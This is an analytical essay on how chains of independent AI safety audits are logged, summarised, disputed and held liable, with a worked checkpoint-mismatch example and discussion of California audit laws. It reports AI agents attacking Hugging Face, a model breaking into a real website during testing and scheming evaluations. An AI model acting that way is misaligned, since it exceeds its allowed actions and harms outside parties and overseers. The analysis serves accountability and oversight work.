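The main benefit for the biosecurity evaluator is that the hardware could hash the weights as it loaded them, giving the evaluator evidence of which checkpoint was answering its questions, even with only chat access. The isolated program could also run an auditor's secret test questions on the developer's secret weights without showing either side the other's material.

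Researchers have run benchmark audits in this kind of hardware, and Ghanem and Al-Bander count those audits as meeting their highest evidence grade for a single evaluation run. Extending the guarantee to a deployed agent that uses outside tools is harder. Their protocol specifies how to do it, but they tested it only on paper, with a hypothetical agent that checks invoices. Even the highest grade doesn't cover an attacker who compromises the secure hardware or the manufacturer's keys, which a government or a very determined developer might manage to do.

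### What a log can't show

A log can be intact even if the audit it records is bad. If the biosecurity evaluator chose a poor planning task, its attestation could contain a wrong conclusion despite having a valid digest, signature and receipt. The log could also be intact if an auditor reported its numbers correctly but described them too favorably, although the signature would make it difficult for the auditor to disown the description.

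A proof can show that an entry is in the log, but not that the log is complete. A developer could hire three auditors, then publish and log only the audit it liked. Requiring everyone to log engagements before testing starts would help, because an engagement with no later finding or withdrawal would stand out. A developer could still hire an auditor without logging the engagement, unless regulators and customers refuse to accept audits that weren't logged in advance.

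A receipt shows when an auditor registered a statement, but not when it did the work. Ojewale and colleagues also point out that a sequence of events doesn't establish that one caused another. If a model became more dangerous after a change to its training data, investigators can use the log to identify that change as a possible cause, but they still have to check whether it was responsible.

Ghanem and Al-Bander's model gives a rough idea of how narrow the benefit is. They compare two audits that both use the same family of AI model as the system under audit. An internal team working from the provider's own logs has no chance of catching an operator who rewrites the records, while an outside firm with a witnessed log catches and reports it 90% of the time. For a duplicate invoice that the audited system missed, the figures are 5.9% for the internal team and 8.9% for the outside firm, and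 even that small gain comes from the assumption that outside firms report more of what they find. The exact numbers mean little, but it seems right that better logs mainly help catch tampering with logs.

Logs could also be used to watch employees. Ojewale and colleagues worry about this, and want access to the logs to be limited and itself logged. An engineer who expects her manager to read every waiver may stop writing down her honest reasons, which would make the log less useful to auditors.

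### The checkpoint mismatch in the log

In the running example, a shared log might have contained these entries, with invented dates and digests:

| Date | Entry | Signed by | Digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Hand-over of checkpoint A | Developer, biosecurity evaluator | 7c1e |
| 16 March | Training resumed from checkpoint A | Developer | 7c1e |
| 30 March | Checkpoint B saved | Developer | e90b |
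| 6 April | Biosecurity finding | Biosecurity evaluator | 7c1e |
| 10 April | Final attestation | Lead auditor | e90b |
| 13 April | Release | Developer | e90b |

The first warning appears in the log on 16 March. The evaluator's claim would expire if the model was trained further, so an evaluator watching the log would have learned mid-trial that its result would be out of date before the trial ended. It could then have asked the developer to wait, or to supply the new checkpoint when it was ready.

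By 10 April, the final attestation has the digest e90b, but one of the findings it relies on has 7c1e. A program could compare the two digests and block registration of the final attestation until somebody resolved the difference. This check works even if the developer never logged the extra training, since it needs only the finding and the final attestation.

A digest mismatch can be harmless. Developers often compress a model before release to make it cheaper to run, which changes the digest but may hardly change the behaviour. The log then needs another signed claim linking the two versions. Without something like this, auditors would see so many harmless mismatches that they would learn to ignore them.

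If the lead had carelessly copied 7c1e into the final attestation, the comparison on 10 April would have shown no mismatch. The release entry on 13 April would have exposed the problem, because the developer was releasing a model that the attestation didn't cover. The hardest case to detect is a developer that records e90b at the hand-over while serving checkpoint A. All the digests would match, and only attested hardware or an independent test of the released model would be likely to reveal the substitution.

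Suppose instead that the entries were accurate but nobody read them until weeks after the release. The log would have changed the argument about who was at fault, even though it would not have prevented anything. The developer could no longer say that it may have mentioned the extra training, because the log would show whether and when it did. And because the finding the lead relied on included the digest of checkpoint A, the lead could no longer claim it took "the model" to mean checkpoint B.

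## How the final attestation summarises the auditors' work

A shared log can contain everything needed to spot the checkpoint mismatch, but most regulators and customers will never open it. They will read the final attestation, or a sentence copied from it. The lead auditor has to leave out most of the detail, and some omissions change what readers will believe.

### What a summary has to keep

For each conclusion in the final attestation, a reader should be able to find:

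- the claims that support it, because "the model meets the policy" could depend on thirty tests or on three;
- who made each claim;
- the assurance level of each claim, since a single level for the whole audit would hide a weak part behind strong ones;
- what the auditors excluded, including risks that nobody examined;
- when the conclusion lapses, which is as soon as any claim it needs has lapsed;
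- any dissent, with the name of whoever disagreed and what they disagreed about.

A summary also has to keep the qualifications in each claim. Apollo Research found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a "substantially higher" risk of catastrophic scheming than its baselines. If the lead auditor cut "substantially", the summary would rule out small increases in risk that Apollo left open. Cutting the baselines would turn the comparison into an absolute judgement, and readers would no longer think to ask how risky the earlier models were.

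The reports the lead receives will probably differ in how much they disclose. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government post, acknowledges that developers, outside evaluators, government agencies and independent researchers follow different disclosure norms, and proposes reporting principles that could apply to all of them. Until evaluators adopt something similar, one contributing auditor may supply ten pages of limitations and another none. The lead shouldn't cut the ten pages to make the two reports look alike, because the auditor that listed no limitations may have been less candid.

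Some audit conclusions depend on evidence that the public can't see. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) tries to mark every place where this happens. A final attestation should keep those marks, because they show outsiders which conclusions they have to take on trust.

### SLSA's Verification Summary Attestation

SLSA, a software engineering standard that grades how securely software is built, already has a format for summarising other people's attestations. A company that installs a program may not want to examine every attestation about the program and its components. It can instead rely on a verifier, which checks the attestations against a policy and signs a Verification Summary Attestation (VSA) with the result.

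Here is a VSA that the lead auditor in the running example might have signed:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Subject | Checkpoint B, digest e90b |
| Verifier | The lead auditor |
| Time verified | 10 April |
| Policy | The developer's safety policy, with its address and digest |
| Input attestations | The digests of the cyber, security and biosecurity attestations |
| Result | PASSED |

Two more fields give the highest SLSA level that the program reached and the number of its components at each level.

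Several of the format's rules would be worth copying. A verifier that lists any input attestations must list all the ones it used, so it can't list only the impressive ones. A verifier that omits the field for components makes no claim about them, whereas an empty field means there are none. A final attestation similarly needs to distinguish "no exclusions" from "exclusions not stated". Users may also accept only particular pairs of signer and verifier, which stops one organisation from signing in another's name. Version 1.1 of SLSA's format adds a field for the versions of the verifier's tools, which would help to trace a faulty tool.

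But the VSA above would hide the checkpoint mismatch. The digest listed for each input identifies the attestation document, not the model the document describes. To find 7c1e, the digest of checkpoint A, a reader would have to open the biosecurity attestation, which the format is meant to make unnecessary. SLSA mentions confidentiality as a benefit, because a software producer can keep a supplier's name secret. The list of inputs is also optional. These are sensible choices for software, but in an audit chain they would let the lead conceal who found what.

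A VSA also has no field for the reasons, uncertainty, dissent or expiry date that a safety judgement needs, and its only results are "PASSED" and "FAILED", so auditors can't report that they couldn't tell. A program either satisfies a build policy or it doesn't, and two verifiers with the same policy and attestations should usually agree. But two competent auditors can read the same biosecurity trial and disagree about whether the planning task was realistic.

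SLSA allows extensions, so auditors could add their own fields to a VSA, but software that reads a VSA must ignore any field it doesn't recognise. If the lead recorded "PASSED" and put its reservations about biology in an extra field, an ordinary program would read "PASSED" and skip the reservations. AI auditors would do better to define a separate predicate type with a required field for reservations.

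### How error rates combine

Aggregation risk applies to safety claims too, so a combination of claims can be much less certain than any one of them. In the running example, the conclusion that the model meets the policy depends on four claims: that the cyber, biosecurity and security results are each correct, and that the auditors tested the version the developer is releasing.

Suppose each claim has at most a 5% chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong can't be more than the sum of the separate chances, which gives a lower limit for the chance that all of them hold:

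P(all four hold) ≥ 1 − (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 80%

If each claim has exactly a 5% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the probability that all four are right is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. It could be as high as 95% if all four claims would fail together, for example because of one faulty tool. Judging the combination by its weakest claim, as the weakest-grade rule does for auditor independence, therefore gives only an upper limit on this probability.

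The 80% limit is useful because it doesn't require the lead to know how the auditors' errors are related, which it usually won't. But the limit falls quickly as the number of claims grows, to 50% with ten such claims and to an uninformative zero with twenty.

The inputs are harder to justify than the arithmetic. A claim supported by a 95% confidence interval may have more or less than a 5% chance of being false, depending on how plausible it was beforehand and whether the test measured the right thing. Nobody in the example had checked for a version mismatch, so nobody had a basis for putting that risk at 5%. And if the four claims don't cover everything in the policy, they can all be true while the conclusion is false. The lead should publish a combined figure only if it can defend each part of it. Otherwise it can still use the calculation privately, as a reason to be less confident in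 its conclusion.

### The discursive dilemma

Several auditors may also judge the same claims, as in a joint audit or at the highest assurance level that Brundage and colleagues propose. Combining their views by majority vote on each claim can produce a contradiction, which the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit analysed in 2002 as the "discursive dilemma".

Suppose three auditors agree that the model meets the policy if, and only if, its help to novices is within the limit and its weights are secure:

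| | Help to novices within the limit? | Weights secure? | Model meets the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Auditor 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Auditor 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each auditor is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. A lead can therefore truthfully say that it followed the majority whether or not it signs. It can count votes on the premises if it wants to sign and report that the model passed, or on the conclusion if it doesn't.

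List and Pettit proved that when propositions are connected in this way, no voting rule can accept every consistent set of individual judgements, give each judge equal weight, treat every proposition alike and always return a complete and consistent answer. Auditors have to give up one of these requirements, and some are easy to give up in a safety audit. There is no good reason to give a penetration tester's opinion on a biology trial the same weight as a biologist's. The lead may also leave the overall question unanswered.

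How the auditors' votes split affects how likely the premises are to be true. Suppose each auditor is right about each premise 90% of the time, their errors are independent, and each premise was as likely as not to be true beforehand. A two-to-one vote for each premise then makes each 90% likely, so the chance that both are true is 81%. If all three auditors had supported both premises, the chance would be 99.7%. "A majority of auditors supported each requirement" describes both cases, but few people would want to release a dangerous model based on the split votes. If the auditors' errors were correlated, the 99.7% figure would be lower.

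If the lead signs a conclusion derived from majority votes on the premises, somebody has to answer for it, even though two of the three auditors reject it. It would be unfair to ask Auditor 2 to defend it, and Auditor 1 can only defend its own opinion. Pettit argues that an organised group can hold judgements of its own and be responsible for them. That is plausible for a long-lived company with a board, but a panel of auditors may dissolve once it has reported, leaving nobody to question.

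The lead auditor should be accountable for the combined result because it chose how to combine the auditors' votes. It should choose the method before seeing any results, state it in the attestation, and publish the table of votes if a different method would have changed the result. If there is no lead, as in a French joint audit, the signatories should publish their separate opinions.

### Qualified, adverse and disclaimed opinions

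When financial auditors can't give a clean opinion, they give a modified one. The IAASB's standard on modified opinions, ISA 705, distinguishes them by what went wrong and how pervasive the problem is. A problem is pervasive if, for example, it isn't confined to particular items in the accounts.

| | Material but confined | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts contain an error | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
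| The auditor couldn't get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

In a qualified opinion, the auditor states that the accounts are fair "except for" a specified matter. In an adverse opinion, the auditor states that they are not fair. In a disclaimer, the auditor declines to give an opinion. The auditor has to explain the reason for any of these in the report.

An "except for" conclusion is less suitable for a safety policy than for financial accounts. Accounts with a doubtful inventory figure can still be useful to a reader interested in the company's debts, but a model that exceeds one limit in a policy does not meet the policy, however well it does on the others. If the lead has no evidence about biological risk, it should disclaim a conclusion on the policy as a whole, because "the model meets the policy, except for biological risk" sounds much more reassuring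 than it should.

When an auditor disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole, ISA 705 doesn't allow it to add clean opinions on individual parts, since these could overshadow the disclaimer. This seems too strict for an audit chain, because different organisations are responsible for the parts, and a bank worried mainly about hacking has a legitimate interest in the cyber result. A reasonable compromise would be to put the disclaimer first and the separate findings after it, under their authors' names.

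The lead also has to specify what its opinion is about. In its May 2026 review, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion on automated research but not the argument for it. This is close to giving a clean opinion on the level of risk and an adverse opinion on the argument.

If denied access affects the auditor's conclusion, the attestation should say so in the conclusion. It should state what the auditor asked for, who refused, what reason they gave, what the auditor did instead and which claims are weaker as a result. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) do most of this in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the METR and Redwood report on the July attack on Hugging Face. They disclose that they could not query the main model involved, and add OpenAI's statement that its own researchers couldn't either because the company had deactivated and encrypted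 the model after the incident. Readers can therefore see that the restriction limited the investigation but was probably not an attempt to obstruct it.

Disclosing a limitation can also remove it, because developers that expect an embarrassing paragraph about missing evidence have a reason to provide that evidence. For their first two visits, Wijk and colleagues had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they noted in a draft that the data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied almost 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simpler search for agents that had used the message board.

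ISA 705 has no separate category for unresolved disagreements, so the lead has to work out how one affects the conclusion. If the biosecurity evaluator thinks the model exceeds the limit and the lead can't show that the evaluator is wrong, the lead doesn't have enough evidence for a clean conclusion. If they only disagree about whether an additional test would have been worthwhile, a clean conclusion may still be justified. In both cases the attestation should set out the two positions and who holds them. "Some reviewers raised concerns" would not be enough, because readers couldn't tell whether the objection came from the biologist or the penetration tester.

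### Publication and redaction rights

A contributing auditor can write a careful limitation into its report and lose it before publication, so the lead needs to know who controlled the text. The METR arrangement at Anthropic and the Apollo pilot at OpenAI divide that control differently. The terms below come from Reuters and NDTV for METR, and from thezvi and Apollo Research for Apollo:

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo |
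|---|---|---|
| What the developer may remove | Narrowly defined redactions | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion |
| What it may not do | Veto findings on risks, incidents or its practices | Ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| What the auditor may say about a redaction | Question it publicly, without revealing the content | Explain how it affects the conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |
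| What the auditor may say about its terms | Its report will describe scope, access and limitations | It can explain the conditions and limits of its work |

The third row probably shows the most important difference. Suppose a developer redacts the number of times its monitoring failed. An auditor with Apollo's published right could say that readers can no longer judge how reliable the monitoring is. An auditor with METR's right could also say that the developer's reason for the redaction is bad. Apollo may be able to object under the dispute resolution section of OpenAI's protocols, but the public would not learn of the disagreement through a private procedure.

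An auditor that publicly contests a redaction can't reveal the missing passage, so readers have to decide whom to believe. An auditor that hopes to be invited back may also not want a public argument. It helps if the auditor routinely assesses every redaction. In its March 2026 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR (2026) judged the redactions against four criteria, including their scope and whether it agreed with the publicly stated reasons. If METR always does this, an objection will look less like a breakdown in the relationship. A regulator allowed to read the passage could settle serious disputes.

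These terms followed hard bargaining. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that in September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and that OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict control over publications on 5 October. One person said that Anthropic's position had changed by 8 October, and a week later the company announced its terms with METR.

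The two companies dispute parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that the description didn't fit all of its discussions and that familiar evaluators controlled their own conclusions and what they published. For new evaluators, it reserves the right to approve reports. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports, that it normally redacts confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

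Reuters relied on unnamed sources, and negotiators often open with demands they expect to drop, so the reporting doesn't prove that either company wanted to suppress bad news. The companies say they worry that evaluators could carry secrets to a competitor. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. METR now has arrangements with both companies, so they don't seem to have barred whole organisations, at least, from working with both.

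The definition of "confidential" may matter more than the promise of editorial independence. Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Someone familiar with past dealings told Reuters that what labs consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an outsider needs to judge a model's risk. An evaluator could therefore have complete control over its wording but be unable to publish a fact its conclusion depends on.

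A final attestation that combines reports written under different terms should state the terms of each. Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier need approval to publish, so a lack of criticism in their reports is weaker evidence than a lack of criticism in a report from METR.

### The parallel reports on the Hugging Face incident

On 26 August 2026, OpenAI published a report on the incident, and METR and Redwood published a joint one. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) compares OpenAI's 37-page report with the 91-page joint report. Hugging Face had published its own account on 29 July. Nobody issued a combined statement, so the case is useful for comparing the two approaches.

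OpenAI's report and the joint report answered different questions:

| Question | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agents do, and why? | Covered, from May onwards | Covered, mostly for 7–13 July |
| What instructions did they receive? | Forlini found that the specific prompt was missing | One of seven agreed questions |
| How far did the break-in go? | Covered | Out of scope |
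| Why did the safeguards fail? | Covered | Out of scope |
| Will OpenAI's remedies work? | OpenAI describes its plans | Out of scope |

Separate reports have clear advantages here because each has identifiable authors, and a reader can notice that one covers the instructions while the other omits the prompt. Wijk and colleagues could also spend several pages on the weaknesses of their own analysis, such as its dependence on AI agents. That discussion would almost certainly have been shorter in a joint statement with OpenAI.

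The auditors could also disclose redactions where they occurred. For intellectual property reasons, OpenAI let them quote only thirty passages of the models' raw reasoning, although their private report had over a hundred. They paraphrased others in curly brackets so that readers could tell them from quotations. A statement on the first page says that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

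That statement covers missing facts but not emphasis. Wijk and colleagues changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stand by their claims, but disclose that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future influenced their judgement calls. It is good that they said so, but changes of emphasis in a summary can matter as much as redactions, because many readers will remember only what comes first.

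The main drawback of parallel reports is that readers may mistake them for independent confirmation of each other. OpenAI (2026) announced in July that the outside assessment would inform its own report, but when both came out, it introduced the outside assessment with the word "Separately". Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit. They had also worked from data that OpenAI supplied. Agreement between the two reports should therefore count for less than agreement between two independent sources.

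The last three rows of the table show the other drawback. Neither outside organisation assessed whether OpenAI's remedies were adequate, and nobody had the job of telling readers that. OpenAI says it engaged advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. The statement doesn't identify the findings, so a reader can't treat it as CrowdStrike's own claim. A lead auditor would have had to ask CrowdStrike what it was willing to sign, or report that no outsider had vouched for those parts.

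It would probably have been best to keep the separate reports and add a one-page guide, written by somebody other than OpenAI, that listed each question, who answered it and who had checked the answer. Even a short guide can introduce mistakes. Forlini writes that METR and Redwood were to look only at 7 to 13 July. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agreed dates began on 26 June, although nearly all the transcripts they reviewed were from 7 July or later. Contributing auditors would catch small differences like this if they could read the summary before publication.

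### Two versions of the attestation

In the running example, the lead auditor might have written:

> Three specialist auditors assessed the model's cyber capabilities, its potential to help novices make biological weapons, and the security of its weights. Each reported results within the limits of the developer's safety policy. We have reviewed their reports and conclude that the model meets the policy.

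The first two sentences are largely defensible. The mistake is in the third, which is about checkpoint B, while part of the second is about checkpoint A. Readers can't tell this from the paragraph. It also presents the number of auditors as a strength, although none of them repeated another's work.

An honest version is longer but still fits on a page. As before, the details are invented:

> We do not conclude that checkpoint B (digest e90b) meets the developer's safety policy, because nobody has tested it for biological risk. The biosecurity evaluator tested only checkpoint A (7c1e) and found its help to novices within the limit, but that finding lapsed on 16 March, when the developer resumed training. We had enough evidence for the policy's other two limits, and checkpoint B was within both. The cyber evaluator tested checkpoint B with safeguards off and found its cyber capabilities within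 the limit. This finding lapses on 10 October, or after further training or a new tool. The security tester tested the developer's servers for two weeks in early April and found that no outsider reached the weights. This finding lapses on 10 July, or if the weights move. All three findings are at level AAL-1. Nobody tested for theft by an employee, for unintended behaviour, or whether the safeguards work, and the policy sets no limits for these. The developer believes that the further training did not affect biological risk, but has given us no test results that support this. The biosecurity evaluator takes no position on checkpoint B. The developer removed one passage about its network from this statement. We agree with its reason, and the passage does not affect our conclusions. We answer for this statement and for comparing the versions, and each auditor answers for its own finding.

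A customer could act on this statement alone, either by waiting for a retest or by using the model only where biological risk hardly arises. A regulator could ask the developer why it is so sure about the extra training. The developer could get a clean statement by sending checkpoint B to the biosecurity evaluator.

The developer would probably prefer to announce that three auditors found the model's results within its safety limits. The lead auditor's contract should therefore require anyone who quotes the attestation to include its first paragraph in full. If there is room for only one sentence, the lead auditor should write it: "Checkpoint B is within the policy's limits for cyber capabilities and security, but nobody has tested it for biological risk."

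## What happens when an attestation proves wrong

Suppose the lead auditor signed the shorter, misleading attestation, and the checkpoint mismatch was discovered a few weeks after release. Customers need to know whether to keep using the model. Other developers will wonder whether to hire the same auditors, and anyone the model has harmed will want compensation. These needs call for different remedies, and none applies equally well to every member of the chain.

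### Four remedies

A correction withdraws or replaces the faulty statement. US financial auditors follow the PCAOB's AS 2905 when this is needed. If they learn of facts that existed when they signed and would have changed their report, they must ask the client to tell the people relying on it. If the client refuses, they must warn regulators and anyone else they know is relying on the report. The lead auditor's mistake would meet this test, because the developer resumed training on 16 March, before the lead signed on 10 April. If training had resumed in May, the attestation would have lapsed, but it would not have been wrong when the lead signed it.

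Professional discipline restricts an auditor's right to practise. Contractual remedies compensate whoever hired the auditor, and liability to outsiders compensates people who had no contract with the auditor.

| Remedy | Developer | Lead auditor | Contributing auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | Stops quoting the attestation and tells users | Withdraws or replaces the attestation | Corrects its own claim, if that was wrong |
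| Discipline | Out of reach, because it isn't an auditor | Possible if some body registers or licenses it | Possible only if it needs its own registration |
| Contract | The lead can claim if the developer misdescribed the model | The developer can claim for poor work | Whoever hired it can claim, often up to a cap |
| Liability to outsiders | Most exposed, because it released the model | Depends on whether it owed them a duty | The same, but harder if the attestation doesn't name it |

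As the lead's client, the developer could sue it for breach of contract, but the developer knew about the extra training and would have trouble presenting itself as the victim. In *Kirschner v. KPMG* (2010), New York's highest court confirmed that a company generally can't recover from its auditors for a fraud that its own managers committed. A developer that was careless rather than fraudulent would have a better claim, but a court might still reduce the damages to reflect the developer's share of the fault.

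Outsiders will usually bring claims against the developer first. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. In the EU, a revised directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective software they put on the market after 9 December 2026, but it doesn't treat auditors as manufacturers.

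### AB 1405: registering AI auditors

California passed two laws about AI auditors in September 2026. The first covers audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a developer needs in order to comply with state law. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), its main rules are:

- **Registration.** From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering with the Government Operations Agency. Registration isn't an endorsement by the state.
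- **Independence.** Auditors can't have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, though a reasonable fee doesn't count as one. They can't evaluate their own work. They also can't assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the developer in the preceding 12 months.
- **Report contents.** The report has to give the scope, results and supporting documentation, and suggest fixes for deficiencies where appropriate. It must also disclose anything within the scope that the auditor didn't assess, and any material gaps in evidence or access. The auditor signs and dates a statement that it followed the law.
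- **Retention.** Auditors keep their reports and supporting documentation for at least ten years. US financial auditors keep theirs for seven.
- **Removal.** A violation is grounds for removal from the registry and referral to the attorney general. The agency must first give written notice and a reasonable opportunity to cure the problem or contest the removal.

The disclosure rule might have helped in the running example, because the lack of any biological test of checkpoint B was a material gap. But the law doesn't require auditors to identify the version they tested. They must give the report to the developer, but no one has to publish it. Members of the public can report misconduct to the agency, though they may never see the document that would reveal it. An auditor's employees are more likely to notice misconduct, and the law forbids the auditor to retaliate against them for reporting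 it.

The opportunity to cure makes sense for a late form. It is less clear how an auditor could cure an attestation that customers have already relied on, though a prompt public correction would be a first step.

The law treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence rules if they comply with their profession's standards, and a different body, the California Board of Accountancy, investigates complaints against them. If an accounting firm leads a chain and a biosecurity laboratory contributes to it, two disciplinary bodies could each examine only part of the same mistake.

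### SB 813: what an audit is worth in court

The second law creates a voluntary tier above registration, the independent verification organisation (IVO). The agency must develop procedures for suspending or terminating an IVO's designation. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the procedures must account for misrepresentations in audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor documentation and lapses in cybersecurity, among other things. Developers may pay IVOs at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result.

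SB 813 doesn't require developers to hire an IVO or have an audit. If somebody sues over harm from an AI model, the fact that an audit met a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq describes the phrase as unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An audit could also count against a developer, for example if it identified a fault that the developer then ignored. An audit of one checkpoint should carry little weight in a case about another, but the law leaves that to the court.

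The provision applies when a defendant's "development, modification, or use" of a model allegedly caused harm. This mostly describes developers and their customers, though it might also describe an evaluator whose own test went wrong, as when a model in Irregular's environment broke into a real website. The provision gives no particular protection to an auditor whose only mistake was signing a false statement.

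### The executive order and the date of the registry

Governor Gavin Newsom brought the timetable forward on 18 September with the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). Mondaq gives the new date for the registry as May 2027 in one place and December 2027 in another.

The registry deadline is almost certainly December 2027. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) reports that the order sets a deadline of 1 May 2027 for the criteria that IVOs must meet and 1 December 2027 for key work on the registry. In The Tribune's *California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and “kill-switch” framework*, Newsom describes moving the oversight of auditors up "by a full year". That fits December better, because the original deadline of 1 January 2029 is 13 months after the December date and 20 months after the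 May one. The ban on unregistered audits still starts in 2029, so the registry may be open for about a year before it is compulsory.

The order also asked for expert recommendations by 16 November. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, carries that date according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, and the governor's office announced it two days later. The report would go much further than the September laws:

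- The state would set baseline safety standards, and developers would need independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).
- IVOs would need a licence, which the state could revoke if they lacked independence or expertise.
- IVOs would give regulators their unredacted findings.
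- The state would consider having officials assign evaluations, so that developers no longer choose their auditors.
- Protection for whistleblowers would extend to contractors and former employees. Depending on the wording, this might cover people who work for an outside evaluator.
- Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days.

Unredacted findings would let a forum see the evidence, and revocable licences would add a real consequence. Both are conditions for accountability that are mostly missing today. The report also proposes funding a public computing project through a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors. This seems counterproductive, because it would make auditing more expensive just as the state tries to get more of it.

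None of this is binding without legislation. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly when he takes office in January.

### None of these laws deals with contributing auditors

Illinois's SB 315 is narrower than California's recommendations. Developers have to implement their own safety frameworks and, from 2028, a third party has to report each year on whether they comply. The audit could therefore find full compliance with a weak framework. Ya Libnan's *Newsom’s big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026), an Axios article, contrasts SB 315 with a Massachusetts Senate bill that would require independent evaluations of the models themselves every four months.

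SB 315 seems to be written for a single auditor. Neither California law mentions contributing auditors, and the executive order changes deadlines but adds no rules about contributing auditors. AB 1405 requires the people who perform an audit to collectively have the necessary expertise, and SB 813 refers to IVOs "employing or otherwise engaging" qualified personnel. Both phrases could include outside specialists, but neither specifies who disciplines them when they make a mistake.

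In the running example, the biosecurity evaluator may not have to register. It measured what a model can do, whereas a covered audit assesses controls, processes or systems. If its trial falls outside that definition, the agency can remove the lead from the registry but has no registration to take away from the evaluator. The lead could stop hiring the evaluator, but any other lead could still use it. California could fix this by requiring every organisation whose finding supports a covered audit to register, or at least by requiring the lead to name them all.

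### Auditors' duties to people who lose money

An outsider who sues an auditor for negligence usually has to show that the auditor owed them a duty of care. Courts have been reluctant to find one when the only harm is financial.

The classic case is *Ultramares v. Touche*, decided by New York's highest court in 1931. Touche audited a rubber importer and supplied 32 signed copies of its balance sheet, knowing that the importer would show them to lenders. The balance sheet showed a net worth of about $1 million, but the importer was insolvent and had invented many of its receivables. Ultramares, which had lent the importer money, sued Touche.

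Judge Benjamin Cardozo accepted that a jury could find the audit negligent, but he held that Touche owed Ultramares no duty of care. He reasoned that such a duty might expose accountants, for a moment's thoughtlessness, to "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". He let the fraud claim go to a new trial because an auditor who claims to know something without any real basis may be committing fraud. In *Credit Alliance v. Arthur Andersen* (1985), the same court allowed a third party to sue for negligence if the auditor knew that party would rely on the report for a particular purpose and had some direct dealings with that party.

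California's rule comes from *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), in which investors in a failed computer company sued its auditor. The state's supreme court held that only the client can sue the auditor for ordinary negligence. Others can sue for negligent misrepresentation if the auditor intended its report to influence them in a particular transaction.

The House of Lords reached a similar position in *Caparo v. Dickman* (1990). Caparo bought shares in an electronics company and then took it over, relying on audited accounts that allegedly showed a profit when the company had made a loss. The Lords held that the auditor owed Caparo no duty as an investor, even though Caparo already held some shares. A statutory audit was meant to help shareholders as a body supervise the company, not to advise any of them on what to buy. The UK Supreme Court also considered the purpose of the auditor's work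 in *Manchester Building Society v. Grant Thornton* (2021). It held the auditor liable because the auditor's advice about an accounting method was meant to help the client decide whether its business model was workable, and the loss came from that decision.

Under any of these rules, a company that read the lead auditor's attestation on the developer's website would probably lose. A bank would have a much better case if the lead auditor had sent it the attestation directly, knowing that the bank was deciding whether to install the model. Stating an attestation's intended readers and purpose therefore helps readers and limits the auditor's liability.

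The contributing auditor is harder to hold liable because a customer can't easily claim to have relied on an organisation it had never heard of. If the lead auditor divides responsibility and names the contributing auditor, the customer can at least identify a statement that the contributing auditor made. The audit's rule for allocating responsibility doesn't bind a court, but it affects what evidence an outsider has.

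### Auditors' duties to people who are physically harmed

The cases about lenders and investors are a poor guide to liability for a biological attack. The victims would suffer physical harm, most would never have read the attestation, and they couldn't have protected themselves by hiring their own auditor.

Courts tend to treat victims of physical harm more generously. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeal court let a woman sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* after she slipped in shoes that carried the magazine's seal of approval. In *Perrett v. Collins* (1998), the English Court of Appeal held that an inspector who certified a home-built aircraft owed a duty to a passenger injured when it crashed, whether or not the passenger had read the certificate. But physical damage isn't always enough for a claim to succeed. In 1995 the House of Lords rejected a claim against a ship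 classification society whose surveyor had let a damaged vessel sail with temporary repairs. The claimants owned cargo on the ship, which sank, and already had their own contracts and insurance.

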